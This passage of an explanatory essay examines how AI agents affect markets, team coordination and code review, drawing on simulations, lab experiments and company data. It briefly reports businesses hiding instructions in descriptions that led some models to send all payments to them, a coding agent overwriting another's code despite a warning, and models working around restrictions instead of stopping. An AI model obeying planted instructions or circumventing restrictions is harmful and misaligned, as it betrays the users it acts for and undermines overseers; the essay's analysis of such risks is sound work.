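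One cause may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This habit does no harm when the offers are equally good, but when they differ, it rewards businesses for replying quickly instead of charging less and makes the agents easy to exploit. Human shoppers are impatient too, but to different degrees. If millions of people used the same model, a business could gain an advantage with all of them by learning a single habit.

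Some businesses in the simulation also invented awards and reviews, or hid instructions in their descriptions telling agents to ignore the competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the businesses that hid instructions. These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. However, the simulated businesses used fixed tactics, while real businesses would keep trying new ones until something worked.

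Bansal and colleagues included no human shoppers, and neither the agents nor the businesses learned from experience, so the simulation can't show how people would adapt. It suggests a remedy similar to the auction after the E-mini's pause. A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and show them to the buyer's agent all at once. Replying in a tenth of a second would then have no advantage over replying in thirty seconds, and the agent would at least consider a better price from a slower business.

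## What carries over to teams and organizations

Coworkers are supposed to want the same result, unlike buyers and sellers, so an agent that acts for the whole system seems better suited to a team than to a market. The closest laboratory parallel to the ring experiment partly supports this. In it, a few simple bots occasionally made what looked like mistakes, which helped groups of people solve a shared problem faster.

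### Three bots that sometimes chose the wrong color

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online for a coloring game. Each group filled a network of 20 positions. Players picked green, orange or purple, could switch at any time and saw only the colors of their neighbors in the network. The group won once no two neighbors had the same color. Everyone earned a bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes.

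In most groups, three bots replaced three people, and nobody told the other 17. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked whether its color was the least common among its neighbors and switched if it was not. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a color at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions.

Human-only groups took a median of 232.4 seconds, and 20 of 30 finished in time. With 10% randomness and the best-connected positions, the median fell to 103.1 seconds, and 17 of 20 groups finished. None of the other eight combinations made a significant difference.

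This example shows how a bad move can help. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbors and both are green. Each also has one orange and one purple neighbor, so any color either of them picks will match a neighbor's, and neither has a reason to switch. If Ann turns purple anyway, she creates a conflict with Cal, her purple neighbor. But Cal's only other neighbor is orange, so he can turn green, ending the last conflict in this part of the network.

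A bot that always followed the rule would never make Ann's move. A random pick changes the bot's color two times in three, so a bot with 10% randomness makes a random switch about every 22 seconds. Three bots with 30% randomness together make one every 2.5 seconds, and people typically need about 1.5 seconds to react. The 30% bots did shorten deadlocks like Ann and Ben's, but created more conflicts overall.

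The 10% bots also changed how people played with one another. Well-connected players became more willing to accept a temporary conflict, players at the edges became steadier, and deadlocks got shorter even between people who had no bot as a neighbor.

The 56% reduction is probably too high. Even if none of the nine combinations had any effect, one would look this good roughly 13% of the time. However, a test of all the conditions together also found a difference, and 20 further groups who knew which players were bots did about as well as groups who did not.

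The experiment complicates the case for predictability. Randomness made the bots harder to anticipate, and the noisier they were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbors, yet the group did better. The group could tolerate the randomness because a wrong color wastes only a few seconds and one click undoes it. Few companies would accept an agent that sent one payment in ten to a random supplier. A little randomness makes more sense for drafts or first versions of a schedule, which people can throw away.

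Everyone in the game also earned money from the same result. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter suggested testing what happens when people have different incentives for local and global coordination. Shirado and Christakis came closer to this in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), which used a public-goods game, where each player is tempted to let others contribute. Among 1,024 people in 64 networks, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in who was connected to whom. In a company, that would mean letting software influence who works with whom, and employees may care far more about that than players in the first game cared about their color.

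### A better player and a worse team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) found that a capable agent can make a team perform worse. They used a Nintendo game in which teams of two have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams formed a "firm" and shared a screen, where their characters could bump into one another. After the sixth of 12 rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

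Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4, according to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut. Only 3% of people beat it. But in the first round after an AI joined, teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had stayed together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last.

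Catching up was still a poor result for a team with a better player. If solo scores added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients and a person with the AI 13.9, or about 9% more. By that measure, the mixed teams started about 15% below their expected total and were still about 8% below it in the last round. Adding solo scores is crude, since teammates can get in each other's way, but the reported differences imply that teams collected about 12.5 ingredients per round.

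Part of the loss came from poorer coordination. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* describes how people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into other players more often. Effort and trust fell too. People seem to have learned to work around the AI, but 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. People were also more suspicious of the AI after playing with it than before.

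The all-human team on the same screen also did worse in the first round after the change, even though it had not lost a teammate. Its decline accounted for half of the firm's loss.

It is uncertain how much of the drop was due to the new teammate being an AI. Teams that lose a familiar partner would probably do worse for a while whoever took over. The study's design, as registered in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), included some teams in which another person replaced the teammate, but the 8% figure compares mixed teams with teams that did not change. When the interviewer asked about this, Kogut pointed to the effect on neighboring teams, but a clumsy human newcomer might also disrupt them.

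The effect of adding an AI member varied with skill. The most skilled players' teams collected slightly more afterward, and Kogut advises companies to start with their most skilled workers. The AI was a character from a pre-2020 console game and could not explain what it was about to do. Today's agents can, but this does not guarantee coordination. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a coding agent that acknowledged another agent's warning about a conflict and then overwrote the other agent's code anyway. That test involved no people, and a person might have insisted that the agent heed the warning.

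### More code than people can read

Software companies now show, on a much larger scale, what happens when agents speed up one step of a shared job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. Colleagues normally read these changes before they become part of the product.

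By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. He et al.'s main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that AI use raised a developer's output by 46%. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The company coped mostly by having software review the code. The share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume tripled, these percentages understate the growth in changes that no person reviewed. The table converts them into approximate counts, starting from 100 changes.

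| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold, until it nearly equaled the company's entire earlier output.

So far there is no sign of a collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is limited reassurance, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. But many of these changes may never have needed a human reader, and the automated reviewers may be good. He and colleagues' data cannot settle this,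 and they come from one company with unusually generous AI budgets.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of changes from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people already reviewed only about 50% of this group's changes, so the fair comparison is with that earlier rate.

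### Why faster coding delays other people

Review queues resemble congested roads. Suppose reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and an average of 8 a day arrive at random times. In the simplest queueing model, a change takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 days to get through. If one more arrives each day, the average doubles to a full day.

The rule for system-optimizing cars, d(F) + F·d′(F), also applies here. With 8 changes a day, an agent that works only for its own developer counts the half day its change will take. An agent that works for the whole company would also count the delay its change causes to the others, 8 × 0.25 = 2 days, for a total of 2.5 days. It would often hold back a minor improvement that the first agent would submit. A target based on accepted changes per engineer leaves out those 2 days.

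But a company, unlike a road authority, can deal with its queue by dropping the inspection. The problem then no longer shows up as delay, so anyone who monitors only speed will think it has gone away.

Even without a queue, speeding up one step may do little for the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The full set of AI coding tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of software releases by only 30%. New apps became somewhat more common in four app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

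Their explanation is that code and human work are poor substitutes. If AI multiplies the amount of code by A while people's effort at the next step stays the same, that step's output is multiplied by

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is how strongly output depends on the supply of code, and ρ is lower the harder it is to replace one input with the other. Demirer and colleagues' estimates imply ρ = −3. If θ is one half, 50% more code raises output by 16%, 180% more raises it by 24%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

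One half is only an illustration. Developers who spend less time coding could also spend more time reviewing, which would raise the ceiling. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because each one may contain more than before. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps failed to attract more use because they were poor or because people had no time to discover them. Still, the gap between 180% and 30% is large enough that an agent should not be judged by how much code it writes.

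### What organizations can decide in advance

Organizations share few of the features that make traffic easy to study. Even when everyone counts minutes, they may disagree about whose minutes matter more. Suppose an assistant can reschedule a meeting in a way that saves a manager 30 minutes but takes 10 minutes from each of nine other people. If the assistant weighs everyone's time equally, it should leave the meeting where it is. If it counts the manager's time more than three times as much as the others', it should move the meeting. The nine would see only that the meeting had moved, so they could not tell whether the assistant was serving the company or the manager.

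Employees cannot leave as quickly as traders can, but they can put in less effort, as the Mario players did. This is less of a problem in traffic, because a wave-smoothing car does not depend on the enthusiasm of the driver behind it.

An agent's possible actions are much harder to list than a car's. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though with minimal real-world impact. People who supervise dozens of agents also have less time to notice such a workaround than a driver has to notice brake lights.

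Organizations have an important advantage over roads because they can assign roles and permissions before an agent starts work. A company can let an agent propose code but not approve it, or draft a payment but not send it. Colleagues then need to know only what the agent is able to do, rather than predict everything it might do. This works only if the software enforces the limits, because a written instruction leaves people relying on the agent to obey it. He et al. recommend deciding beforehand which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

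A company can also control the pace at which agents submit work. In the queue above, changes took half a day because they arrived irregularly and review times varied. If the same 8 changes arrived at even intervals and each took a tenth of a day to review, each would be finished in that time, without waiting. Real changes vary too much for that, but agents could still submit work at a steady rate instead of in bursts, much as a wave-smoothing car holds a steady speed. Reviewers would also know roughly how much work to expect each morning.

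If one agent limited how many code changes it submitted, this would achieve little if other developers' agents submitted more in response, as drivers cut into a gap that another driver leaves. Nobody can easily stop drivers from doing this, but an employer can set the same limit for every agent. The limit would have to cover lines of code as well as the number of changes, or developers would submit fewer, larger changes.
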